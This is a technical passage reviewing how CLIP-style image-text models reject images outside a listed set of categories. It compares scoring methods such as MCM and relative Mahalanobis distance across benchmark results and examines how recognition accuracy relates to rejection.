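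The argument that the shared space reveals novelty depends on the text encoder, which turns a name such as "dog" into a reference point, or prototype. The alternative is to build a prototype from images, for example by averaging the embeddings of many labelled dog images.

Mahalanobis distance is a common way to use such averages. For an image embedding $z$ and a category $c$ it is

$$\text{MD}_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

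where $\mu_c$ is the average embedding of the category's training images and $\Sigma$ describes how much images vary around their category's average. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes a deviation count for more in directions where listed images vary little. The system rejects an image if its distance to even the nearest category is too large.

Ming and colleagues compared MCM with Mahalanobis distance using the same CLIP-B image encoder. With the full ImageNet list and the usual four collections of plants, scenes and textures to reject, MCM had an average AUROC of 90.77% and Mahalanobis distance had 73.14%. They also ran three harder tests, with these FPR95 results:

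| Listed categories | Images to reject | MCM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-20, with related categories | 5.00% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-10 | 12.91% | 43.03% |
| Waterbirds | Similar backgrounds with other objects | 5.87% | 2.21% |

One reason for MCM's large advantage in the first row may be that names filter out irrelevant features. MCM depends only on differences between an image's similarities to the labels. With ten labels, those differences involve at most nine directions in the 512-dimensional embedding space. Lighting, background and pose have little effect on the score unless they make one name fit better than another. Mahalanobis distance uses every direction, including the irrelevant ones. This explanation works less well for the full ImageNet list, because 1,000 names can cover all 512 dimensions. Ming and colleagues add that estimates of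 $\Sigma$ can be inaccurate when there are many categories and few samples.

Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, gives the opposite result. The images to reject might show a boat on water. If the list contains only two kinds of bird, MCM depends entirely on how much better one fits than the other and ignores how badly a boat fits both. The same weakness appeared with Oxford-Pet. Averages of real bird images don't have this problem. Both methods did far better than a fine-tuned CLIP classifier, which accepted 39.57% of the images it should have rejected, probably because fine-tuning led it to rely on the backgrounds.

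Ming and colleagues conclude that joint image-text features are better than visual features alone. But plain Mahalanobis distance is only one way of using visual features, and a small change to it makes a large difference. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single average of all the listed images:

$$\text{RMD}_c(z) = \text{MD}_c(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

where $\text{MD}_0$ uses the average and the variation of the whole collection. A direction in which all categories have the same average and vary equally adds the same amount to both terms and cancels.

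For example, suppose embeddings have only two features. The first averages 3 for dogs and −3 for cats, and the second, brightness, averages 0 for both. Within each category, both features have a variance of 1. Over the whole collection, the first feature has a variance of 10 because the category averages are far apart, while brightness still has a variance of 1.

An unusually bright photograph of a typical dog has the values 3 and 3, and its Mahalanobis distance to the dogs is 9. An out-of-list animal photographed in ordinary light has the values 0.5 and 0 and a distance of 6.25, so the plain score ranks it as more acceptable than the dog. Subtracting $\text{MD}_0$, which is 9.9 for the dog and 0.025 for the other animal, gives −0.9 and about 6.2, so the dog now fits better.

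Adaloglou and colleagues tested several such scores on CLIP ViT-G, and the table gives their AUROC values. "Names only" is their version of MCM. "Nearest neighbour" is an image's similarity to the closest training image. The last row is their own method, pseudo-label probing, which labels the training images automatically with CLIP's text encoder, then trains a linear classifier on the image features.

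| Score | Needs | CIFAR-100 listed, CIFAR-10 rejected | CIFAR-10 listed, CIFAR-100 rejected | ImageNet listed, ImageNet-O rejected | ImageNet listed, NINCO rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | Category names | 94.2% | 97.3% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| Mahalanobis | Labelled images | 73.1% | 91.1% | 88.1% | 81.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Labelled images | 96.3% | 98.8% | 92.4% | 89.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | Unlabelled images | 87.6% | 98.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
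| Pseudo-label probing, energy score | Names and unlabelled images | 95.0% | 98.5% | 91.4% | 88.7% |

Relative Mahalanobis distance beats scoring with class names in all four tests, so the poor result for plain Mahalanobis distance doesn't show that CLIP's visual features lack the information needed to recognise unfamiliar images. Nearest neighbour, which needs neither names nor labels, does about as well as class names in the two ImageNet tests. Names still have a practical advantage, since a user can type a new list without collecting any images.

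The two studies used different models, so they don't directly contradict each other. The benefit of the relative distance may also depend on the features, since Li and colleagues found that it made little difference, or worsened results, for vision transformers trained on ImageNet labels.

Results from pseudo-label probing suggest that names and visual features work well together. Probing raised ViT-G's AUROC on NINCO from 83.4% to 88.7%, but its accuracy on ImageNet's own categories improved by only 0.5%, so the improvement in rejection can't come mainly from better recognition. With the smaller CLIP-B/16, probing helped with plants and NINCO but was worse than names alone at rejecting scenes from SUN (88.7% AUROC compared with 91.9%).

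### The modality gap

In CLIP-style models, image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. This gap makes raw similarities hard to interpret, because even the embedding of a correct caption usually points in quite a different direction from that of its image. In their ImageNet-100 test, Ming and colleagues set the raw-similarity threshold for accepting an image at about 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees.

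The gap also gives a geometric meaning to the average similarity that MCM in effect subtracts. An image's average similarity to the labels equals its similarity to the average of the label vectors, so it measures how close the image is to the region containing the labels. A photograph can have a high raw similarity simply because it is closer to that region than most photographs are.

This helps explain why MCM improves so much on raw similarity for textures. With the full ImageNet list, the raw-similarity rule accepted 86.61% of texture images at the usual threshold, while MCM accepted 57.77%. The texture images may lie close to the labels as a group without matching any one of them well.

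### Similarity to listed and unlisted prompts

Lee and colleagues used CLIP-B/16 and ImageNet to compare image embeddings with text prompts for listed categories and with extra prompts such as "an unrelated object". Images from listed categories were usually more similar to the correct prompt than to any wrong one, with average similarities of about 0.51 and 0.22. The 0.51 average is hard to reconcile with Ming and colleagues' similarities for the same model, which mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the order of the two averages is more reliable than their values.

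They then added as many unlisted prompts as there were listed ones. The score is the same as MCM's, except that the unlisted prompts also appear in the denominator:

$$S(x) = \frac{\exp(s_{\text{best}}/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K+M}\exp(s_i/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{\text{best}}$ is the highest similarity to a listed prompt, K is the number of listed prompts and M is the number of unlisted ones. If an image resembles the unlisted prompts, the denominator is larger and the score is lower. Lee and colleagues found that adding the unlisted prompts reduced the overlap between the scores of listed and out-of-list images in all four collections they tested. The encoder was the same with and without the extra prompts, so the embeddings must already have contained information that a comparison with the listed prompts alone did not use. The results depend on the wording of the prompts.

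The table combines their FPR95 results with those of Ming and colleagues for raw similarity and MCM. All the results use CLIP-B/16 and the ImageNet list, but the studies may differ in details such as prompt wording.

| Images to reject | Raw similarity | MCM | With unlisted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 61.66% | 30.91% | 23.80% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 64.39% | 37.59% | 30.52% |
| Scenes (Places) | 63.67% | 44.69% | 29.82% |
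| Textures | 86.61% | 57.77% | 47.38% |

Plants are the easiest to separate with all three scores, and textures are the hardest. When Lee and colleagues projected the image embeddings onto two dimensions, the textures also clustered closely with the ImageNet images. Such a projection can distort distances, but this one agrees with the error rates. Textures weren't the hardest for every CLIP model. CLIP-RN50, which has a different kind of image encoder, accepted 39.24% of the textures but 44.51% of the Places images.

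Lee and colleagues argue that CLIP does better than purely visual methods because text helps it detect unfamiliar concepts. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of text, since the visual methods used networks trained on ImageNet, whose training data and features differ from CLIP's. They also state formally that CLIP does at least as well as the worse of an image-only system and a text-only one. But they put the text-only system's performance at about zero, so this doesn't show that CLIP beats the image-only system.

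In their results, CLIP-B/16's average FPR95 was 32.87%, compared with 52.60% for the best visual method. On textures alone, however, ODIN, a visual method applied to a ResNet-50, did slightly better than CLIP-B/16, with 47.00% against 47.38%. Names and generic prompts seem to help much more when an image shows a recognisable thing or place than when it shows only a surface pattern.

Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers. Adaloglou and colleagues cite an estimate that 25.6% of Textures and 59.5% of Places overlap with ImageNet's categories. For example, a close-up labelled "honeycombed" may show a honeycomb, which is an ImageNet category. If many Places images also belong to ImageNet categories, a low acceptance rate on Places isn't clearly a good result.

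NINCO avoids this difficulty because its creators checked that none of its 5,879 images shows an ImageNet category. In Adaloglou and colleagues' tests, CLIP-B/16 with names only had an FPR95 of 83.09% on NINCO, far worse than its 52.15% on plants. Ming and colleagues had measured 30.91% on the same plants, a difference that Adaloglou and colleagues attribute to different model weights.

The distance between an unfamiliar image and the nearest name also depends on the list of names. CLIP-B/16 separated ImageNet-10 from its related categories well, but that list had only ten names, which were far apart. With 1,000 names, an object outside the list is more likely to closely resemble a listed category, and the score is less likely to separate the two.

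Part of that merging comes from the score rather than the encoder. On NINCO, ViT-G's AUROC was 83.4% with class names only, and 90.4% when Adaloglou and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same image features with ImageNet's labels and used the energy score. The embeddings therefore allowed at least 7 percentage points more separation than the name-only score achieved. The remaining 9.6 points to a perfect AUROC may reflect details that the encoder discarded or that neither score captured.

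## How often do these models accept images they should reject?

In published tests, CLIP-style models accept anywhere from less than 0.1% to nearly 90% of the images they should reject. Most of this variation comes from differences in which names are on the list, which images the model should reject, and how closely those images resemble the named categories. Researchers mostly use two test designs, which give very different impressions of how often the models wrongly accept images.

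### Rejecting images from other datasets

In the more common design, the images to accept come from one dataset and the images to reject come from others. Ming and colleagues used this design for their main MCM results, changing only the category list and keeping the same four collections of plants, scenes and textures to reject. At the usual threshold, CLIP-B/16 accepted 0.08% of the out-of-list images with a list of 196 car models, 7.09% with 200 bird species, 32.58% with 100 ImageNet categories and 42.74% with all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

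The almost perfect result for cars measures only whether CLIP can tell a car from a fern, a kitchen or a patch of knitted wool, not whether it would reject a car model that is missing from the list.

The 42.74% was respectable in 2022. MOS, a method that trains on ImageNet's labelled images, accepted 39.97% of the images in the same collections. The larger CLIP-L/14 accepted 38.17%, and averaging five prompts for each category name, such as "a blurry photo of a dog", reduced that to 35.23%.

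### Removing the correct label

Miller and colleagues instead removed each ImageNet photograph's own label from the list. They tested six classifiers: CLIP; SigLIP; ALIGN, a similar model from Google; CoCa, which also learns to write captions; and ImageBind and LanguageBind, which add sound and other inputs to the shared embedding space.

They report precision at 95% recall and recall at 95% precision. The second measure is the share of right answers still accepted when the threshold is strict enough that 95% of accepted answers are right.

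Neither is the same as Ming and colleagues' acceptance rate, but the counts make it possible to convert one into the other. For CLIP:

1. CLIP labelled 31,023 photographs correctly with the full list, and 95% of these is about 29,472.
2. These make up 46.2% of everything CLIP accepted, so it accepted about 63,800 answers in total.
3. The other 34,300 or so are open-set errors. There were 50,000 out-of-list cases, so CLIP accepted about 69% of them.

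The last column of the table gives the result of the same calculation for all six models, using the precision and recall from each model's best-performing confidence score.

| Model | Correct with full list | Precision at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision | Out-of-list cases accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31,023 | 46.2% | 3.4% | 69% |
| ALIGN | 32,618 | 48.1% | 8.6% | 67% |
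| CoCa | 31,725 | 46.8% | 3.5% | 69% |
| SigLIP | 37,851 | 52.1% | 2.2% | 66% |
| ImageBind | 38,405 | 56.3% | 5.6% | 57% |
| LanguageBind | 39,243 | 58.4% | 11.1% | 53% |

SigLIP's recall is uncertain because the paper gives 2.2% in one table and 5.2% in another. The models with more correct answers also tend to accept fewer out-of-list cases.

The recall column shows the share of correct answers kept under a strict threshold. If the threshold were set so that 95% of accepted answers were right, CLIP would keep only about 1,050 of its 31,023 correct answers, and even LanguageBind would keep only about 4,400 of 39,243.

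The precision figures are lower than they would be in many real uses, because the test has more out-of-list cases than correct answers. With 5,000 out-of-list cases instead of 50,000, CLIP would still accept 69% of them, but its precision would rise from 46% to about 90%.

Some of the open-set errors are mistakes CLIP also made when the list of labels was complete. It mislabelled 18,977 photographs then, and removing the correct label doesn't change its answer for these because the wrong label it chose is still on the list. The remaining errors are probably harder to detect, because Miller and colleagues found that softmax scores separate correct answers from ordinary misclassifications better than from open-set errors.

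The 69% isn't strictly comparable with Ming and colleagues' 43%. Miller and colleagues' CLIP labelled 62% of ImageNet correctly, compared with about 67% for CLIP-B/16, so some of the difference may come from a weaker model. The thresholds also differ, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Ming and colleagues set theirs to keep 95% of all listed images, including those the model mislabels. These tend to have low scores, so keeping them requires a lower threshold, which lets in more out-of-list images.

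### Splitting one dataset in half

A third approach takes all the images from one dataset and removes half the labels at once, rather than one at a time. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024) introduced OODDB, a benchmark for large pretrained models, in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*. They randomly split each dataset's categories in half, put one half on the list and used images from the other half as the ones to reject. They did this three times for each of five datasets, which cover textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and common objects.

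The car test is much harder because the list has 98 car models and the images to reject show the other 98. CLIP with MCM performed poorly on this test and on textures and aerial photographs, but it did well on common objects.

Results for DINOv2, a large model trained only on images, depended heavily on the test design. Cappio Borlino and colleagues averaged the example images for each listed category and scored each test image by its distance from the nearest average. When the list contained ImageNet's categories and the images to reject showed plants, scenes and textures, the AUROC was 92.5%. Within the five datasets it averaged 79.0%, even though those lists were much shorter. Comparing each test image with its nearest example instead gave an AUROC of 79.8%, and with this method DINOv2 accepted 66.7% of the images it should have rejected.

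CLIP did best in another part of the benchmark, where the examples and the test images come from different visual styles, such as photographs and sketches, with an AUROC of 81.7% compared with 72.2% for DINOv2. MCM uses only the category names, not the examples, so this difference in style can't affect it. But the names have to describe the categories well. When Cappio Borlino and colleagues used CLIP's image embeddings with example images instead of names, the results improved within a single dataset but got worse across styles.

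### The length of the list

A longer category list gives an out-of-list image more names to resemble, and it can also force the threshold down. Ming and colleagues note that images from listed categories tend to have lower top similarities when there are more categories, which brings their scores closer to those of the images to reject.

Their results depend on which categories are listed as well as how many. With ten ImageNet categories, MCM accepted 0.33% of the out-of-list images. If every name had the same independent chance of being wrongly matched to an image, the rate would be about 3% with 100 names and 28% with 1,000. The actual rates were about 33% and 43%, so most of the increase came between ten and 100 names. The ten categories imitate those of CIFAR-10, which are a few broad kinds of animal and vehicle, while the 100 are a random selection from ImageNet. The lists of cars and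 birds are about twice as long as that selection, but MCM accepts far fewer plants and scenes with them because each list covers only one subject.

*COOkeD* makes a closer comparison, using the same images to reject with a list of 200 ImageNet categories and with the full 1,000. With CLIP-B/16 and MCM, the AUROC for images similar to the listed categories was 84.6% with the shorter list and 68.9% with the longer one. For dissimilar images, it was 96.9% and 91.3%. The images to accept also changed, so list length may not explain the whole drop, but the results suggest that longer lists lower AUROC most when the images to reject are similar to the listed categories.

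Miller and colleagues found that as they added category names to the list, the models became less accurate and also worse at rejecting images whose label was missing. This was a limited test of listing every possible category so that no image falls outside the list. The added names came from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and were related to ImageNet's categories but not their closest relatives.

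The length of the list can also affect which score works best. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested random subsets of ImageNet's categories against a fixed set of images to reject. Raw similarity fell further behind MCM as the list grew, so a comparison made with 1,000 names may be a poor guide for a list of 20.

### Mislabelled test images

Some of the images that models are supposed to reject actually show a listed category, so the test counts a correct answer as an error. De la Jara and colleagues even found a photograph that appears in both Places and ImageNet.

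The effect could be large. MCM accepted 57.77% of the texture images when all of ImageNet was on the list. If 25.6% of those images overlap with ImageNet's categories, as in the earlier estimate, and MCM accepted 95% of the overlapping ones, its acceptance rate for the rest would be about 45%.

The same correction fails for Places, where the estimated overlap is 59.5%. If MCM accepted 95% of those overlapping images, they alone would bring its acceptance rate to 57%, but it accepted only 44.69% of all Places images. Either the estimate is too high or the overlapping images score lower than ordinary ImageNet photographs, perhaps because the listed object is a small part of a larger scene. Subtracting the overlap is therefore not enough to correct the old results.

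To avoid this problem, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein created NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of hand-checked images covering 64 categories (*In or Out?*, 2023). They also cleaned samples of older test sets. They found that many rejection methods work better than people had thought once correct answers no longer count as errors. But they also found that most methods don't work reliably with every classifier, and that many combinations of method and classifier fail even very simple tests.

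CLIP-B/16 accepts 83% of the images in NINCO, so a clean test set isn't necessarily an easy one. ImageNet-OOD is a larger alternative, also made up of hand-selected images. It has 31,807 images in 637 categories, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

Mislabelling also affects tests that remove an image's correct label from the model's options. If a photograph shows a keyboard and a mouse but ImageNet labels it only "keyboard", removing that label still leaves "mouse" as an option. The test counts "mouse" as an error, even though it is a reasonable answer. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes accurate labels and is unsuitable for weakly labelled datasets.

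### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of these figures are from 2022 to 2024. Newer comparisons often use OpenOOD, a shared benchmark that separates images similar to the listed categories from dissimilar ones. For ImageNet, the similar images come from NINCO and from SSB-hard, a collection of categories chosen because they resemble ImageNet's.

*COOkeD* tested several CLIP-based scores in this way and added two of the Torino datasets, PatternNet (aerial photographs) and DTD (textures). The table gives AUROC for CLIP ViT-L/14. The "best" columns show the highest result among five scores: MCM, GL-MCM (which also uses parts of the image), two versions of TAG (which averages over altered prompts), and NegLabel (which adds negative labels).

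| Listed categories | Similar images, MCM | Similar images, best | Dissimilar images, MCM | Dissimilar images, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 | 73.3% | 77.9% | 91.5% | 94.8% |
| ImageNet, 200 | 87.2% | 89.4% | 97.2% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1% | 83.0% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| PatternNet, 19 | 81.3% | 84.8% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| DTD, 23 | 65.9% | 69.4% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

The "best" columns slightly overstate performance, because the best score differs by row and a user wouldn't know beforehand which to choose. NegLabel was best in both columns for the full ImageNet list but worst at rejecting similar textures and aerial photographs. Even the best score stayed below 70% for similar textures, although the list had only 23 names.

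Some of those texture errors are hard to blame on the model, because the list includes "polka-dotted" but not "dotted", and "striped" but not "banded" or "lined". A person might well make the same errors. The aerial photographs have similar problems, with "parking lot" on the list and "parking space" among the categories to reject.

CLIP doesn't have the best results on ImageNet either. SCALE, a method for ordinary classifiers, reached 81.4% for similar images and 96.5% for dissimilar ones with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels. COOkeD, which combines CLIP with trained classifiers, did about as well, at 81.7% and 95.2%. The OpenOOD leaderboard lists a much higher 95.2% for CombOOD on similar images, but COOkeD reports that this couldn't be reproduced with the published code. Oddly, CombOOD also scores lower on dissimilar images, at 90.2%, than on similar ones.

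An average over similar images can hide large differences. COOkeD's combination had an AUROC of 88.4% on NINCO but only 75.1% on SSB-hard.

All these tests use ordinary photographs as the images to accept. When COOkeD added images with a changed appearance to that set, such as artistic renditions and corrupted photographs, zero-shot CLIP-B/16's AUROC fell from 75.1% to 66.2% on NINCO and from 88.5% to 81.9% on plants. The added images tend to get lower scores, so a threshold that accepts them also accepts more images that it should reject.

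The widest recent comparison is by De la Jara and colleagues, who tested seven scores on 17 datasets. No score was reliable on all of them. With CLIP, every score accepted at least 89% of the images it should have rejected on its worst dataset. MCM accepted an average of 42.6% of such images when related datasets were grouped together.

Which score worked best depended on the list of categories. On a sample of bird photographs, MCM accepted 23% of the images it should have rejected, while raw similarity accepted 2%. MCM did worse because it discards the overall similarity that distinguishes images of listed categories from other images, as it did with the pet breeds in Oxford-Pet. MCM did better than raw similarity on ImageNet, where photographs of listed categories usually match one name much better than the rest. It was close to chance on satellite images and simple line drawings, because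 even images of listed categories didn't clearly match any one name.

De la Jara and colleagues also repeated the tests with two newer image-text models. Changing the model changed which score was best in 7 of 13 cases, with the same list and images. They recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average, and retesting a score whenever the list or the model changes.

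## Do models that recognise more reject less?

Across different models, those that label listed images more accurately also tend to be better at rejecting out-of-list images. But the two abilities can conflict within a single model, at least in conventional networks. In experiments, training these networks to reject unfamiliar images made them worse at recognising familiar categories in noisy photographs, although their accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed.

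### Accuracy and rejection in conventional classifiers

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers that were more accurate on their training categories also tended to be better at rejecting images from other categories, even though fitting the training categories very closely might teach a classifier little that helps it notice others. They trained a small network with three methods on several small datasets, each time holding back some categories as the images to reject. The correlation between accuracy on the known categories and AUROC for rejecting the others was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

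They then tested classifiers of several designs on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The images to reject came from a larger version of ImageNet, which arranges its categories in a tree. They used distances in that tree to choose 1,000 categories similar to the listed ones and 1,000 dissimilar ones. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar categories and 0.63 for the dissimilar ones. Among ResNets, a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

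A vision transformer didn't fit the trend. Vaze and colleagues note that its pretraining data included some of the categories it was supposed to reject. CLIP's training data probably includes most such categories too, so a trend found in classifiers trained without them may not apply to CLIP.

They explain the trend through calibration. Training a classifier with the standard loss on infinite data would produce a perfectly calibrated model. A model with lower test error is probably closer to perfect calibration, so its low confidence should more reliably indicate that an image belongs to none of the listed categories. The last step is weak, because a model can be well calibrated on images from the listed categories and still be unable to reject others.

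Better evidence comes from changing one network's training. Vaze and colleagues trained the same small network for longer, with more varied images and with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct label slightly below 100%. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known categories and 180 to reject, its AUROC was 82.7%, compared with an earlier published result of 57.7%. The changes also improved its accuracy.

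Models with almost the same accuracy can still differ in how well they reject unfamiliar images. On a dataset of bird species, a plain classifier had an accuracy of 86.2% and ARPL, a more elaborate method, had 85.9%. When the species to reject resembled the known ones, the plain classifier's AUROC was 79.3% and ARPL's was 75.5%.

### Accuracy and rejection in image-text models

Miller and colleagues checked whether the trend holds for their six image-text classifiers. The table shows accuracy with the full list of ImageNet labels and two measures of rejection when the correct label is missing. AuPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all thresholds.

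| Model | Accuracy | AuPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 71.5% | 79.7% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 71.7% | 79.0% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 74.7% | 81.0% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 76.2% | 81.0% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 79.1% | 82.8% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 80.7% | 83.9% |

AuPR rises with accuracy at every step, partly because a more accurate model starts with more good inputs in this test. AUROC doesn't have this bias. The correlation with accuracy, calculated from the table, is 0.94 for AuPR and 0.87 for AUROC.

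The comparison includes only six models, which fall into two groups, three with accuracies near 64% and three near 77%. SigLIP is ten points more accurate than ALIGN but has the same AUROC. Miller and colleagues warn that the trend may not hold at every threshold. For example, at their strictest threshold, which requires 95% of accepted answers to be right, ALIGN keeps more of its correct answers than either SigLIP or ImageBind. The models also differ in size and training data, so we can't tell from this comparison what made some of them better.

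Ming and colleagues compared two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP. The larger, CLIP-L/14, was 6.27 points more accurate on ImageNet than CLIP-B/16 (73.28% against 67.01%), and its average FPR95 with MCM was 4.57 points lower. The drop in FPR95 came mostly from the two collections of scenes, where it fell by about nine points. On textures, FPR95 rose from 57.77% to 59.88%, though some of that rise may reflect correct recognition, because textures and ImageNet categories overlap. The next section uses Tu and colleagues' comparison of many more CLIP models to examine the effect of training data.

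### What a correlation across models can hide

A strong correlation across models is compatible with a trade-off inside every one of them. Suppose each model has an overall quality $q$ and a setting $t$ that favours recognition over rejection. Its recognition score is $q+t$ and its rejection score is $q-t$, so adjusting $t$ always gains a point of one at the cost of a point of the other. If $q$ and $t$ vary independently across models, the correlation between the two scores is

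$$\frac{\sigma_q^2-\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_t^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_t$ are the standard deviations of $q$ and $t$. If quality has a standard deviation of 8 points and the setting has one of 2 points, the correlation is 60/68, or 0.88. That is as strong as the correlation for similar ImageNet categories, even though the trade-off in this invented example is total.

Someone choosing among finished models can still use the correlation to make a reasonable guess that the more accurate one will also reject better. The correlation is also evidence against the idea that better recognition normally makes rejection worse. But it doesn't show what will happen when someone adjusts a particular model. To find that out, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change one thing at a time.

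### The same labels with a different score

Ming and colleagues came close to doing this when they trained linear classifiers on CLIP's fixed image features. The table compares these classifiers with zero-shot CLIP for both model sizes, on the usual four collections of images to reject.

| Classifier and score | CLIP-B accuracy | CLIP-B FPR95 | CLIP-L accuracy | CLIP-L FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
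| Zero-shot, MCM | 67.01% | 42.74% | 73.28% | 38.17% |
| Trained, largest softmax probability | 79.39% | 59.89% | 84.12% | 53.71% |
| Trained, energy score | 79.39% | 35.92% | 84.12% | 29.42% |

In every row, the larger model is both more accurate and better at rejecting. Comparing the first two rows suggests the opposite, because training raised CLIP-L's accuracy by nearly 11 points while its FPR95 was more than 15 points worse than MCM's.

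The energy score removes this apparent trade-off. It uses the same trained classifier and doesn't change any image's label, yet it reduces CLIP-L's FPR95 from 53.71% to 29.42%. That 24-point reduction is about five times the difference between the two sizes of CLIP when both use MCM. Comparing classifiers without considering the score can therefore suggest a trade-off that has little to do with what the models recognise.

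Ming and colleagues explain that ordinary classifier training already pushes the correct category's score far above the others, so a softmax exaggerates the classifier's confidence. CLIP's similarities are much closer together. The effective temperature probably matters too, because MCM's softmax is almost linear over CLIP's similarities, but the same formula gives a trained classifier's top category a probability close to 100% when its score is at least ten above the others.

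Recognition can also improve without much effect on rejection. When Ming and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on Food-101, its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 92.5%. Its AUROC was 99.5%, compared with 99.4% for MCM before fine-tuning. Rejection had almost no room to improve on such an easy test, but it didn't get worse.

### The best object detector made confident errors

The pattern is much less clear for object detectors. Miller and colleagues tested seven, using mean average precision (mAP) as the standard score for finding and naming objects. ViLD had the highest mAP, at 46.4%, but the lowest AuPR, at 60.1%. The correlation between mAP and AuPR across the seven detectors, calculated here from their results, is −0.16. The correlation between mAP and AUROC is 0.55, and ViLD has the second-highest AUROC. Neither correlation is strong evidence with only seven detectors.

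ViLD made exactly 300 open-set errors per image, which suggests that its output has a fixed limit. This many errors lowers its precision, but OV-DETR, another of the detectors, also made 300 per image and had an AuPR of 75.8%. At a threshold where 95% of accepted detections were correct, OV-DETR kept 47.3% of its correct detections and ViLD kept only 15.4%. ViLD therefore gives high scores to more of its errors than OV-DETR does, although its mAP is higher than OV-DETR's 43.0%.

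ViLD also used a larger image network (ResNet-152) than the other six detectors (ResNet-50), which may explain some of its advantage in mAP. The result shows that a good detector can be bad at rejection, but not that improving its detection made it worse at rejection.

### A sketch of a dog and a photograph of a wolf

These accuracy figures all come from ordinary test images. The case for a conflict between recognising and rejecting is stronger when the model must also accept listed categories whose appearance has changed. If dogs are listed and wolves are not, the model has to ignore the large visual differences between a photo and a pencil sketch of a dog, but still detect the small ones between a dog and a wolf.

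The unusually bright dog photograph in the Mahalanobis example had the same problem. Plain distance ranked an out-of-list animal as more acceptable than the dog, while relative distance cancelled out the brightness and ranked them correctly. The conflict is unavoidable only if the score can't distinguish a change of appearance from a change of category.

### A theorem about the conflict

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, call the problem the "sensitive-robust dilemma" and offer a proof. They mainly consider classifiers that learn from labelled images and also from a separate collection of out-of-list images. For the out-of-list images, training adds a penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, which is lowest when the classifier gives all K categories the same probability. Its lowest value is log K. The theorem is

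$$\text{loss on changed images} \;\geq\; C - \sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}-\log K}\right] - 2d$$

The left side is the average cross-entropy loss on listed categories with a changed appearance. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over out-of-list test images, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the classifier.

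The term $d$ measures how differently classifiers can behave on changed images and out-of-list images. It is the largest value, across all pairs of classifiers of the same type, of how much their predictions disagree on changed images minus how much they disagree on out-of-list images.

The proof starts from a classifier whose penalty is close to the minimum, so its predictions for out-of-list images are close to an even split. If $d$ is small, its predictions for changed images must also be fairly even. Changed images have definite labels, so fairly even predictions can't give a low loss on them.

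But a model can have a high loss and still be accurate, as CLIP shows. With 1,000 labels and similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, a softmax at MCM's temperature of 1 can't give any label a probability above about 0.12%. The loss is then at least 6.7, close to the 6.9 it would be if every label were equally likely. CLIP-B/16 still labels 67% of ImageNet correctly, because the right label only has to score slightly higher than the others.

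The bound is also loose. If every image has one certain label, the proof limits $C$ to at most $1-2/K$, so the theorem never requires a loss above 1. A classifier that always gave the correct label a probability of 37% would have a loss of about 1, yet it would classify every image correctly if no other label had as high a probability.

$d$ can be as large as 1, and nothing follows from the theorem once $d$ reaches 0.5. Zhang and colleagues argue that $d$ should be limited because some out-of-list images closely resemble listed ones. However, $d$ depends on the most extreme pair of classifiers, and large networks are probably flexible enough to agree on one group of images and disagree on the other. The theorem is therefore more useful as a description of how the conflict could arise than as proof that it must.

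### Training one network to reject

The experiments are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained conventional networks with and without the penalty, and tested their accuracy on ordinary images and on the same images with random noise added. The table includes their own method, Decoupled Uncertainty Learning (DUL). ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's categories.

| Listed categories | Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR95 |
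|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | With penalty | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels only | 80.99% | 55.95% | 74.63% |
| CIFAR-100 | With penalty | 80.21% | 45.48% | 22.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | DUL | 81.30% | 56.27% | 12.49% |
| ImageNet-200 | Labels only | 85.15% | 74.84% | 58.23% |
| ImageNet-200 | With penalty | 84.92% | 74.75% | 53.62% |
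| ImageNet-200 | DUL | 85.65% | 75.59% | 49.14% |

On CIFAR-10, the penalty greatly improved rejection. It reduced accuracy by only 0.07 points on ordinary images but by almost 15 points on noisy ones. Researchers who tested only on ordinary images would have missed nearly all of this loss.

On ImageNet-200, the penalty lowered accuracy on noisy images by only 0.09 points, but it also improved rejection much less. Replacing the largest softmax probability with the largest raw score did slightly better than the penalty, with an FPR95 of 51.62%. This change needed no extra training, so it couldn't affect accuracy.

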